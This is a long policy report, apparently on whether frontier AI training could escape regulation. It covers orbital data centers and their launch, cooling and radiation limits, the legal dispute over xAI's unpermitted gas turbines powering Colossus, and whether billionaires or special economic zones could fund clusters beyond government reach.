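1,095 launches × 150 tonnes ÷ 4 GW ≈ 41,000 tonnes per GW

At today's launch cost, lifting that weight would take about $62 billion, far more than the whole data center costs on Earth. Adding the other costs from Forethought's conservative case brings the total to about $100 billion, or 2.6 times the cost of a grid-connected site. Canales reports that estimates from four independent models range from roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost of computing on the ground. Much of the gap between the optimists and the skeptics may therefore come from differences in the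 launch cost they assume.

### What Starship has to achieve

Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage called the ship. Forethought's estimates of its launch cost follow a simple formula:

cost per kg = (booster cost ÷ booster flights + ship cost ÷ ship flights + operations) ÷ payload

The model implies that a booster costs $60 million and a ship $30 million. If each flies ten times and operations cost $5 million per flight, a launch costs $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram. With 25 flights each and slightly cheaper operations, the cost falls to about $51 per kilogram. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the cost is about $228 per kilogram. These are SpaceX's own costs, and an outside customer would presumably pay more.

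Starship has advanced since Forethought published the model. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites, although an engine shut down early and cut the mission short (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). The next flight, in November, also reached orbit, and the launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights but sent that flight's booster into the sea because of safety concerns (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026).

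SpaceX has recovered both stages, but never from the same flight. To reach $100 per kilogram, it would also have to fly each ship about ten times without expensive repairs to its heat shield, which Elon Musk has called the biggest remaining problem.

### A slow case and a fast case

In Forethought's slow case, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030. A fleet of 18 ships, each flying every six days, then puts about 4 GW into orbit during 2031. In the fast case, rapid reuse arrives by 2027, SpaceX has at least 48 ships by early 2028, and they make more than 10,000 flights that year. Up to 100 GW is running in orbit by the end of 2030, about as much as forecasters expect companies to build on Earth by then.

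In the fast case, Starship would also release the new Starlink satellites in 2026, which has happened. The rest of that case looks very unlikely, because US regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year, enough for roughly 0.5 GW.

SpaceX has an even more ambitious goal of adding 100 GW of orbital computing every year. Its stock market filing says this "will require thousands of launches per year". If that means 5,000, each launch would need to carry 20 MW, more than five times as much as in Forethought's slow case. To meet its goal, SpaceX would need either satellites far lighter per megawatt than Forethought assumes or tens of thousands of launches a year.

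The launch limit would constrain a single training run far less than it would constrain an industry in orbit. With chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's Abilene site, the 290,000 H100-equivalents for a run of 10^27 FLOP would draw about 230 MW and need about 64 Starship launches, less than half of the current annual limit. A cluster for 10^24 FLOP would weigh about 10 tonnes and could go up on one existing rocket.

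### Cooling in a vacuum

Skeptics often start with the problem of heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiation because no air or water surrounds it. In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Tokos (2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square meters) of radiators.

Forethought's more hopeful analysis implies a similar area for a large site. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Forethought calculates that a panel radiating from both sides sheds 633 watts per square meter at 20 °C and 866 watts at 40 °C, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At those rates, 200,000 square meters of panels could cool a data center of about 130 to 170 MW. Tokos doesn't give the size of the data center in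 the calculation, but if it was in that range, the two estimates are consistent.

The weight of the panels is much less certain. Forethought assumes carbon-fiber radiators that weigh 3.6 kg per square meter with their plumbing, so 200,000 square meters would weigh 720 tonnes and fill about five Starships. The International Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, get rid of only 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, a 126 MW site would need about 9,700 tonnes of radiators, enough to fill about 65 Starships. NASA has tested much lighter panels on the ground, but nobody has flown radiators that perform as well as Forethought assumes at anything like this scale.

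Cooling therefore looks more like a cost than a physical barrier. Forethought estimates that radiators no better than the space station's would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at $250 per kilogram, and about $1.7 billion at $50. Tokos's stronger objections are that orbital data centers have no clear proof of concept and that maintenance in space is difficult.

### Why training is harder than inference

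A satellite can answer a user's question without exchanging data with other satellites, so a scattered fleet is well suited to inference. Training normally needs much faster links than today's commercial inter-satellite lasers, which carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers.

If Epoch AI's calculation for home internet connections is scaled up to 100 gigabits per second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about seven minutes of communication per update, or about three years over a full training run.

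Forethought concludes that slow links will probably confine orbital data centers to inference, at least early on. That seems right for ordinary training, but it may not hold for low-communication methods such as DiLoCo. A 500-fold cut in traffic would reduce the three years to about two days. Satellites with 100-gigabit links would be much better connected than the volunteers who trained Covenant-72B over the internet.

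Splitting a training run across many satellites would waste compute. A satellite with the solar array of a new Starlink gets about 50 kW, enough for about 60 H100-equivalents, so 290,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4,600 satellites. Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that training across so many separate sites takes about five times as much compute as training in one cluster. A fleet that performed 10^27 FLOP would therefore produce a model about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 2×10^26 FLOP. Larger satellites would waste less compute and could more easily hold the whole model in memory.

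Failed chips also cannot be repaired in orbit. Nobody knows the failure rate of large clusters in space, but Forethought assumes a loss of 9% a year, which compounds to 38% over five years. The power and cooling equipment for the failed chips is wasted too. These losses matter much less for a 100-day training run than for a business that needs five years of revenue.

Radiation gradually damages chips and flips bits in their memory. Google exposed one of its TPUs to a proton beam and found the first memory irregularities at 2.7 times the dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 km, but no permanent faults at 20 times the five-year dose. Radiation gets much worse higher up. Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 km to start degrading within one or two years even with shielding, and some of Starmind's altitude bands would reach that region. Thicker shielding would help,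 and it costs little compared with the chips.

Error-correcting memory repairs nearly all flipped bits. Forethought estimates that each chip would still have 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year, which comes to between 8 and 80 a day for 290,000 chips. Ordinary faults could already stop such a cluster about 144 times a day, so these errors would be a nuisance but probably not decisive. An undetected error could do more harm, because it might corrupt a saved copy of the model.

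### Close formations and docked modules

Two designs could make ordinary training possible in orbit. In one, Google's Suncatcher, satellites would fly in a tight cluster, at most a few kilometers apart, where lasers might carry 1 to 2 terabits per second. At that speed, communication for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take two to four months instead of three years. The operator would have to keep the satellites in a dense formation, with every laser pointed precisely at a neighboring satellite. A 10^27 cluster would need thousands of 50 kW satellites, so this design probably has to start with much smaller training runs.

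Starcloud wants to dock modules of about 40 MW to a central structure with one huge solar array. Cables could connect the chips as in a normal data center. Six modules could reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But by the weight estimate above, each module with its share of panels and radiators would take about 11 Starship launches. Nobody has attempted to assemble a data center in space, and Forethought considers Starcloud's published costs too optimistic.

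The design would also affect enforcement. A docked station would be a single target, whereas an attacker would have to disable thousands of satellites to stop a large fleet. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, compared with a few million to replace a satellite. Debris from an attack would also threaten the attacker's own satellites.

The hardware would be hard to hide in either design. Astronomers already object that Starmind's satellites could be bright and that heat from their computers could disturb infrared telescopes. But outsiders can't tell from a satellite's brightness or heat whether it is training a model or answering users' questions.

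### How much training orbit could hold

The ranges below are rough estimates of the total computing power in orbit and the largest training run it could support. The two can differ because chips that exchange data too slowly can't all train one model efficiently.

| Date | Power in orbit | All computing, FLOP in 100 days | Largest training run, FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 1–500 MW | 9×10^24 to 9×10^27 | 5×10^24 to 1.4×10^27 |
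| End of 2035 | 0.1–100 GW | 2×10^27 to 7×10^30 | 7×10^26 to 7×10^28 |

The lower figure for 2030 assumes a test fleet of about 20 satellites, though SpaceX could launch fewer and still keep its license. The upper figure assumes a full year of approved Starship launches, all carrying data centers. Both assume chips with two to four times the performance per watt of those at Abilene, and the training column accounts for the compute lost because the satellites are scattered. Even the upper figure is less than a tenth of the 1.6×10^28 FLOP that a frontier training run would use at the end of 2030 if frontier training compute only doubled each year.

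The range for 2035 is wider because it depends on whether Starship becomes cheap and whether one of the two designs works. It runs from Canales's pilot fleet to Forethought's fast case arriving five years late. Meeting the Starmind deadline of 100,000 satellites, at 50 kW each, would bring the total to about 5 GW. The training column assumes that between 40 MW and 1 GW is connected well enough to act as one cluster, with chips 4 to 16 times as efficient as Abilene's. If the compute used in frontier runs kept doubling every year, it would reach about 5×10^29 FLOP by 2035, several times the column's upper figure.

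A treaty limit is much easier to reach. Any fleet in the table could pass 10^24 FLOP, and by 2035 a well-connected fleet could probably pass 10^27 FLOP.

### Who could launch it

Only SpaceX, which also owns a frontier AI laboratory, is likely to be able to launch hundreds of megawatts before 2030. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, but its launches can't become as cheap as Starship's without a reusable upper stage, and the company has shelved its work on one. Europe, Japan and India have no comparable program. Tokos notes that OneWeb and Amazon, two of SpaceX's main competitors in satellite internet, already depend on SpaceX for launches.

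China is the most likely exception in the 2030s. Forethought expects China's 150-tonne Long March 9 to first fly between 2030 and 2033. Chinese companies are also learning to recover smaller rockets. LandSpace recovered the first stage of its Zhuque-2E for the first time in August 2026, according to Milbank's *August 2026 Space Business Review* (2026).

A billionaire or a small host state that wanted a frontier-scale cluster in orbit would therefore need SpaceX's cooperation, and later perhaps China's. The US government could stop SpaceX from launching it, and the Chinese government has similar power over Chinese rockets. A 10-tonne payload, enough to violate the strictest draft treaty, could also launch on other rockets, including New Glenn. The best time for inspectors to examine the chips would be before launch.

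## How xAI built Colossus ahead of its permits

In the best-documented case of a frontier AI cluster operating before regulators had acted, Elon Musk's company xAI powered its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, with dozens of gas turbines that had no air permits. xAI and Mississippi's regulator say the turbines for the second data center didn't need permits, and no court has yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The dispute is about air pollution rather than AI rules, but it shows how long a large cluster can operate while its legality is disputed.

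### From an empty factory to 1.5 million H100-equivalents

On June 5, 2024, the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Local officials had already spent months in private talks with the company, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC's lawyers represent opponents of the project, so its timeline reflects their perspective.

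xAI put its machines in an empty factory, and by early September 2024 it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in operation. The company gives the construction time as 122 days. If that is right, work began in early May, a month before the public heard about the project. xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 130 to 150 MW, far more than the local grid could supply to the site at first. xAI began installing gas turbines there shortly after the announcement.

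In March 2025, the chamber announced a second data center, Colossus 2, in the Memphis neighborhood of Whitehaven. Its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought a former power station site in July 2025. The first three turbines arrived on August 1, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against xAI by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, but the court papers still use the old name.

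xAI chose gas because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on its schedule, as Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, explains. Waiting would have been expensive. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a 500 MW site that opens a year late could lose $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue. xAI's loss might have been smaller, since it uses Colossus 2 to train its own models, which brings in no money directly.

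### What the Clean Air Act requires of a gas turbine

Under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, each state writes a plan for meeting national air quality standards. Once the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. A company must get a permit before it starts to build a major source of pollution. In areas that officially meet the standards, including Southaven's county, a major source is one that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year.

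To get this permit, the company must show by modeling that the new source won't push pollution above the national standards, and must install the best available control technology, which the regulator determines case by case. The public can comment on the application. Mississippi's plan also requires a construction permit for smaller stationary sources unless one of 15 exemptions applies. Mobile sources are exempt, but the NAACP points out that the list contains no exemption for temporary sources.

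The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines in Southaven at the start of 2026 could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-causing nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. The threshold applies to what a plant could emit, so actual emissions may be lower. The NAACP also alleges that only the 14 smallest turbines have selective catalytic reduction, equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

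The main legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer is stationary. Under the EPA's emission standard for turbines, a turbine is stationary if it is not self-propelled and not meant to be propelled while it works, and it may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability". By that definition, the Southaven turbines look stationary. The NAACP says that xAI laid concrete pads for them, connected them to gas and power lines, and gave some exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building.

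### How the regulators applied the rules

The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits in Memphis. When SELC asked in August 2024 for any permits for the site, the department had none. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines, and the department granted it on July 2, 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived. According to SELC, the decision also created a policy letting any company install and run turbines without permits if they are "temporary". SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group. In December 2025, the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

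Before building in Mississippi, xAI consulted the state's Department of Environmental Quality. Its vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, wrote to the department on July 25, 2025, and received an answer four days later. The department told xAI that the turbines would be exempt because they were mobile, since each sat on a trailer, and temporary, since each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The department still maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules (Lin 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

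xAI therefore has a better defense in Mississippi than the phrase "without permits" suggests, because it consulted the responsible agency and relied on the answer. But some of the turbines are no longer temporary even by the department's own test. The 12 months for the first three ran out around August 1, 2026, and the department has let xAI run some of the turbines for five more months because their permanent replacements are late.

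xAI has promised to take the temporary turbines away. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports an agreement with the state to remove all of them. A permanent plant of 1.2 GW will replace them, according to Morales (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will remove all 69 of its unpermitted turbine power*. The permanent plant does have an air permit. xAI applied in January 2026 to run 41 turbines, and the state approved the application on March 10, three weeks after a public hearing at which, by SELC's account, nobody spoke in favor. SELC has appealed that decision as well, arguing that the permit relies on faulty pollution data.

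When the EPA revised its emission standard for turbines on January 9, 2026, it said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits, according to SELC. But it has brought no enforcement case against xAI. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in July the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed a Justice Department motion to end the NAACP's lawsuit. His support for the motion does not strictly contradict the EPA's position on permits, because the motion is mainly about who may enforce the law, and the government can choose not to enforce a permit requirement.

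### How many turbines there were

Reports give very different numbers of turbines because xAI had two sites and kept adding machines. On October 31, 2026, TechCrunch quoted SELC's figure of 35 while CNBC gave the NAACP's figure of 27, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Neither figure was current, since the 35 matches SELC's count in Memphis in April 2025 and the 27 were in Southaven at the start of 2026.

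Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) puts the number of turbines in Southaven in June 2026 at 57. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, counted 59 in its *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. A month later, state regulators counted 69. By the end of August, xAI had shut off 11 of them, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026).

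| Date | Site | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Memphis | 15 | xAI's permit application |
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 | Aerial photographs (SELC) |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | Aerial photographs (NAACP) |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | Aerial photographs (NAACP) |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 or 59 | Route Fifty; Earthjustice |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | State regulators (Gaffney) |

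SELC says xAI added six turbines in March 2026, but in April the NAACP still alleged "at least" 27, which may be a cautious count. The 41 turbines in the state permit are for the permanent plant, so they don't belong in the table.

The power available in Southaven rose from 495 MW in January to about 1,775 MW in July, comparable to Mississippi's largest power plants. Outsiders had trouble tracking the turbines even though the site was no secret. Gaffney reports that the July turbine count was more than double what the company had previously acknowledged. In Memphis, the mayor said in April 2025 that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. SELC then commissioned thermal images of the site, which showed more than 30 in operation.

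### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter, usually after giving 60 days' notice. They can't sue if the state or federal government is already diligently pursuing a court case. The NAACP gave its first notice about the Memphis turbines on June 17, 2025. xAI then removed all the turbines that had no permit, according to SELC, although a new grid connection was also reducing the need for them.

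The NAACP sent a second notice, about Southaven, on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14. It wants the court to shut down the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the alleged unpermitted pollution while the case continues. Its lawyers said xAI had added turbines after receiving the notice, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

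The penalties alone might not deter a company in a hurry. If a court treated each of the 69 turbines as one violation and imposed the maximum penalty, xAI would owe about $8.6 million a day, or $3.1 billion a year. Cleanview estimates that 1,775 MW of AI computing could bring in $18 billion to $21 billion a year. A court might count the violations differently, and the data center may not need all that power at once. Still, an order to switch off the turbines looks like a far greater threat to xAI than the fines.

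#### The case for xAI

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the suit. It argued that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, and that the NAACP has no right to sue under the Clean Air Act. In a later filing, it accused the NAACP of trying to interfere with the permitting and enforcement decisions of the agencies that Congress put in charge, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). xAI also argued that suits of this kind are unconstitutional because they hand the government's power to enforce the law to private groups.

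The Justice Department went further on June 15 and claimed that the government could end the case itself. According to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026), the department argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to carry out federal law, which includes deciding not to act against a violation. Because the NAACP is seeking penalties that would go only to the US Treasury, the department says it is doing the government's job against the government's wishes.

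The department also cited national security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that xAI's model Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He warned that limits on its energy supply or spare computing capacity could impair military use. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that a shutdown would badly disrupt the state's economy.

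#### The October rulings

On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that allows it to dismiss a citizen's suit. Congress had let a government block such a suit only by bringing and diligently pursuing its own. Brown considered the national security argument irrelevant to whether the Act allowed dismissal. The government had tried to appeal before she issued her order, and the appeals court had refused to pause the case.

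Four days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States".

On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's motion. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that the NAACP may sue. On the constitutional point, she wrote that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves are not using the government's executive power. Stan reports that she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but said that this view did not bind the court.

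Brown's refusal to dismiss the case means only that it can go ahead. She has not found that xAI violated the Clean Air Act, though her ruling on mobile sources removes one of the company's main defenses. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page that tracks the case, lists no decision on the injunction. Its latest update is the October 30 ruling.

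### How other companies build quickly

AI companies that want to build quickly often generate gas power on site. The developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene sought a Texas air permit for the site's gas plant of about 360 MW. Meta arranged for two 200 MW gas plants at its Prometheus site in Ohio, where it also put servers in large tents to save time. Ohio regulators approved the first plant in 2025, before it began operating.

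These companies also build fast, though not as fast as xAI. Construction at Abilene began in June 2024, the month of the Memphis announcement, and OpenAI started using the site about a year later. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, which uses grid power, took roughly as long to go from farmland to its first working buildings. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that xAI installed about 200 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, while a similar amount at Abilene took 15 months.

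xAI gained part of its lead by moving into existing buildings in Memphis, while the builders at Abilene and New Carlisle started with open land. The first Colossus cluster was also much smaller than the sites that OpenAI and Amazon were planning. Skipping permits therefore explains at most part of the difference between 122 days and a year.

xAI stands out for how much power it generated under a disputed exemption. In Southaven, the state approved the permanent plant less than two months after xAI applied. If xAI had applied in July 2025 instead of asking for an exemption, and the state had worked as quickly, xAI might have had a permit by September, before most of the turbines started. But it would have had to install the best available pollution controls on all of them, and might have had to wait for that equipment. xAI may have saved more time by avoiding those controls than by avoiding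 the permit process itself.

### What the case implies for AI rules

The delays were long enough for xAI to finish a large training run. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, a week after Shelby County issued its first permit. xAI had finished training the model before the county approved any turbines, although the cluster also drew power from the grid.

On November 5, 2025, xAI's consultant told the state that nearly all of the first 18 turbines in Southaven were operating. The consultant had put the 18 turbines' combined output at about 400 MW. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 230 MW with newer chips, before cooling. xAI had enough power to start such a run that day, though there is no evidence that it did. The run would have ended on February 13, 2026, the day the NAACP sent its notice.

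These dates are still weak evidence about anyone trying to escape AI regulation. The location of Colossus was public, photographers flew over it, reporters stood outside the fence, and xAI's managers corresponded with regulators. An actor who needed to hide could not have operated under that much attention. American courts also had jurisdiction over xAI, and a judge could have ordered the turbines off at any time during the dispute.

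The regulators also had a legal reason, however weak, to let the turbines run. A ban on large training runs would presumably contain no exemption that a local official could grant in four days. It might also let inspectors stop a run before hearing arguments, whereas the NAACP had to give notice, sue and then ask for an injunction. An AI rule that depended on ordinary lawsuits would face the same delays.

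The government's behavior is more worrying for AI rules than the speed of construction. In Southaven, the authorities knew about the turbines and had power over xAI, which met the first two conditions for effective regulation. But the state chose not to use that power, and the federal government tried to stop a private group from enforcing the law, partly because the military was using Grok. A government that depends on a company's model could have the same motive to protect the company from rules about training.

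The Clean Air Act at least gave the neighbors another way to go to court. Nearly every major federal environmental law has a citizen-suit provision like this, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. AI laws don't necessarily have them. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer. The law's whistleblower protections let certain employees sue, but the general public has no similar right.

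## Ventures backed by billionaires

Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and through it xAI, is the richest person in the world and the most obvious candidate to train frontier AI on his own terms. Other rich people might invest in ventures at sea or in special economic zones, or fund their own secret projects. Any billionaire could afford a cluster that would violate the stricter draft treaties. Perhaps 20 could afford one that reaches 10^27 FLOP, the low end of a frontier run in late 2026, but their money would not put them beyond the reach of governments.

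### What a fortune can buy

A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $6 billion, assuming about $40 billion per gigawatt over five years. The 10^27 FLOP cluster costs about $10 billion with newer chips.

On December 1, 2026, Forbes put Musk's fortune at $890 billion, Jeff Bezos's at $377 billion and Larry Page's at $244 billion, according to InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Most of this wealth is in shares, whose value can change quickly. Musk's fortune fell from $1.33 trillion to $684 billion in just over a month in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang lost $44 billion in November, more than a gigawatt of data center capacity costs. An owner who sold a large block of shares would also push down the price and might lose control of the company.

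No public data show how much cash these people could raise. The last column of the table assumes each could raise a tenth of their fortune, roughly the share Musk raised by selling Tesla stock in 2022, when he bought Twitter. In March 2026, Forbes counted more than 3,400 billionaires, according to Scripps News, and 20 people with over $100 billion, according to Manx Radio. Most of the other counts are interpolated, assuming the number of people falls by slightly more than half each time the fortune doubles.

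| What the money buys | Cost | Billionaires with at least this much on paper | Billionaires who could pay with a tenth of their fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 H100s, for 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | $9 million | All 3,400 | All 3,400 |
| 2,900 H100s, for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | $90 million | All 3,400 | All 3,400 |
| 100,000 H100s for five years | $6 billion | 460 | 35 |
| 290,000 newer H100-equivalents, for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | $10 billion | 260 | 20 |
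| 1 GW for five years | $40 billion | 55 | 1 (Musk) |

Bezos only just misses the last row, so the exact count there means little.

More people will be able to afford a cluster of a given size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028 at a capital cost of $66.3 billion, or $13,000 each, compared with $31,000 at OpenAI's Abilene site. At that price, about 60 people could pay for the 10^27 cluster with a tenth of their present fortunes. But the cost of a frontier run has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier cluster costs $10 billion now and follows that trend, it will cost about $120 billion by the end of 2028, which is more than a tenth of even Musk's fortune.

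Companies can raise and spend far more than individuals. SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each in June 2026, as Tokos notes, which comes to about $75 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic will spend as much in eight months as the whole 10^27 cluster costs.

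### Founders who control large companies

A founder with enough votes can direct that kind of money without owning all of it. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect most of the board, according to its *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing. Musk holds nearly all of these shares, and SpaceX expected him to have about 82% of the votes after the listing.

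Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also controls his company. According to a February article in Fortune (2026), President Trump said Meta planned to spend $50 billion on its data center in Louisiana. A tenth of Zuckerberg's personal wealth of $218 billion would cover less than half of that.

SpaceX is the strongest case because it owns launch vehicles, satellites and an AI laboratory. If it used all the chips at its Colossus 2 data center for one training run, they could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, the top of the likely range for a frontier run in late 2026. But SpaceX would have to stop serving its customers, one of which, Anthropic, pays it $15 billion a year. In 2025, SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion.

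### What SpaceX depends on

SpaceX buys its AI chips from outside suppliers through individual purchase orders. It has no long-term contracts with them, so a supplier could stop selling at short notice. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX says large-scale AI in orbit would take "significantly more" chips than it can now get. It has its own chip project, Terafab, but lists it among the risks to investors. Forethought also expects chip production, rather than launch capacity, may be the main limit on orbital computing by the time Starship is ready.

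Every launch also needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration. PolicyRisk's *What Space Exploration Technologies Corp told the SEC could break it* quotes the prospectus as saying that delays in these licenses "would materially delay or disrupt our operations". The satellites need radio spectrum too, which the Federal Communications Commission licenses. The US government could use these powers to stop an orbital project before launch, but not to stop a data center in Memphis, where it would have to rely on the courts, the electricity supply and whatever AI laws apply.

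About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, roughly $3.7 billion in 2025, comes from the US government. In a passage quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026), SpaceX acknowledges that if it broke procurement rules, it could lose existing contracts and the chance to win new ones.

Public shareholders have less power over SpaceX, since they can't outvote Musk, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money. The listing has also made the company easier to monitor, since much of what outsiders know about its chip supply and AI revenue comes from documents it had to file.

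Billionaires whose wealth is in shares depend on states, though scenarios about them often assume that wealth makes them independent. Their shares are worth something to them only while courts and stock exchanges recognize their ownership. The ten richest people on Forbes's December list are all US citizens, so the US government has power over each of them. It could cut a project off from capital markets and insurance or sanction its owner.

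Other governments can reach a billionaire's companies too. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court took $3.3 million from the accounts of Musk's social network X and SpaceX's satellite internet service Starlink to cover fines against X. The sum was tiny, but the court collected part of X's debt from another company with the same owner. AllMind AI's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* reports that SpaceX's prospectus cites this episode as a risk.

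### How SpaceX can push back

The US government also depends on SpaceX, which may make officials reluctant to act against it. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security program and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

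In June 2025, after Musk and Trump fell out in public, the White House told NASA and the Defense Department to list their SpaceX contracts for a possible retaliatory review. Space Odyssey Hub reports that the government canceled none of them. That fits the view that the government had no good alternative to SpaceX. But the two men later reconciled, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened in a longer conflict.

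xAI has used the military's reliance on its Grok models as an argument in the lawsuit over its gas turbines in Southaven. On October 12, 2026, it told a federal appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company said that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if a judge ordered the turbines off. It added that the site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

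xAI has an obvious interest in making the damage sound large. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley made a narrower claim in his June declaration. He said that xAI uses Colossus 2 to train and upgrade Grok, as ESG Dive reports, and that the military would suffer if those upgrades slowed. For AI regulation, the narrower claim matters more, because it is an argument for letting a company continue to train.

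These arguments have helped xAI get political support but have not ended the lawsuit. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, is among the lawyers who signed the department's October 23 request to block the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

SpaceX probably has more leverage over the Pentagon through its rockets than through Grok. According to The Decoder, Grok is one of four AI models that support critical operations on the military's classified networks, so the Pentagon has three alternatives to Grok but far fewer for launches.

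This leverage works best when the government is divided or wants the project to continue. It would be much weaker against a president and Congress determined to stop a training run. It also wouldn't protect a secret run, since the military can't rely on a model it doesn't know about. SpaceX therefore seems more likely to weaken or delay AI rules than to operate beyond them.

### Investors in special zones and floating ventures

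Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, advertises building approval in weeks and lets companies choose among several building codes. This could appeal to someone who wants to build a data center quickly. Próspera says its investors include the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the venture capital firms North Island Ventures and BoostVC. But no one seems to have announced an AI data center there. Próspera's *The Next Generation Nearshoring Hub* describes the zone's 2026 expansion in the city of La Ceiba as a place for manufacturing.

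By its own account, Próspera is also under Honduran jurisdiction, much like a municipality. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera has kept operating, which suggests that investors can hold out against a hostile government for years. Honduras might act faster if the United States were pressing it to close a forbidden AI cluster.

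Trump has proposed building "freedom cities" on US federal land. None seems to have an AI data center yet, and the federal government would have to grant any exemption from its own rules.

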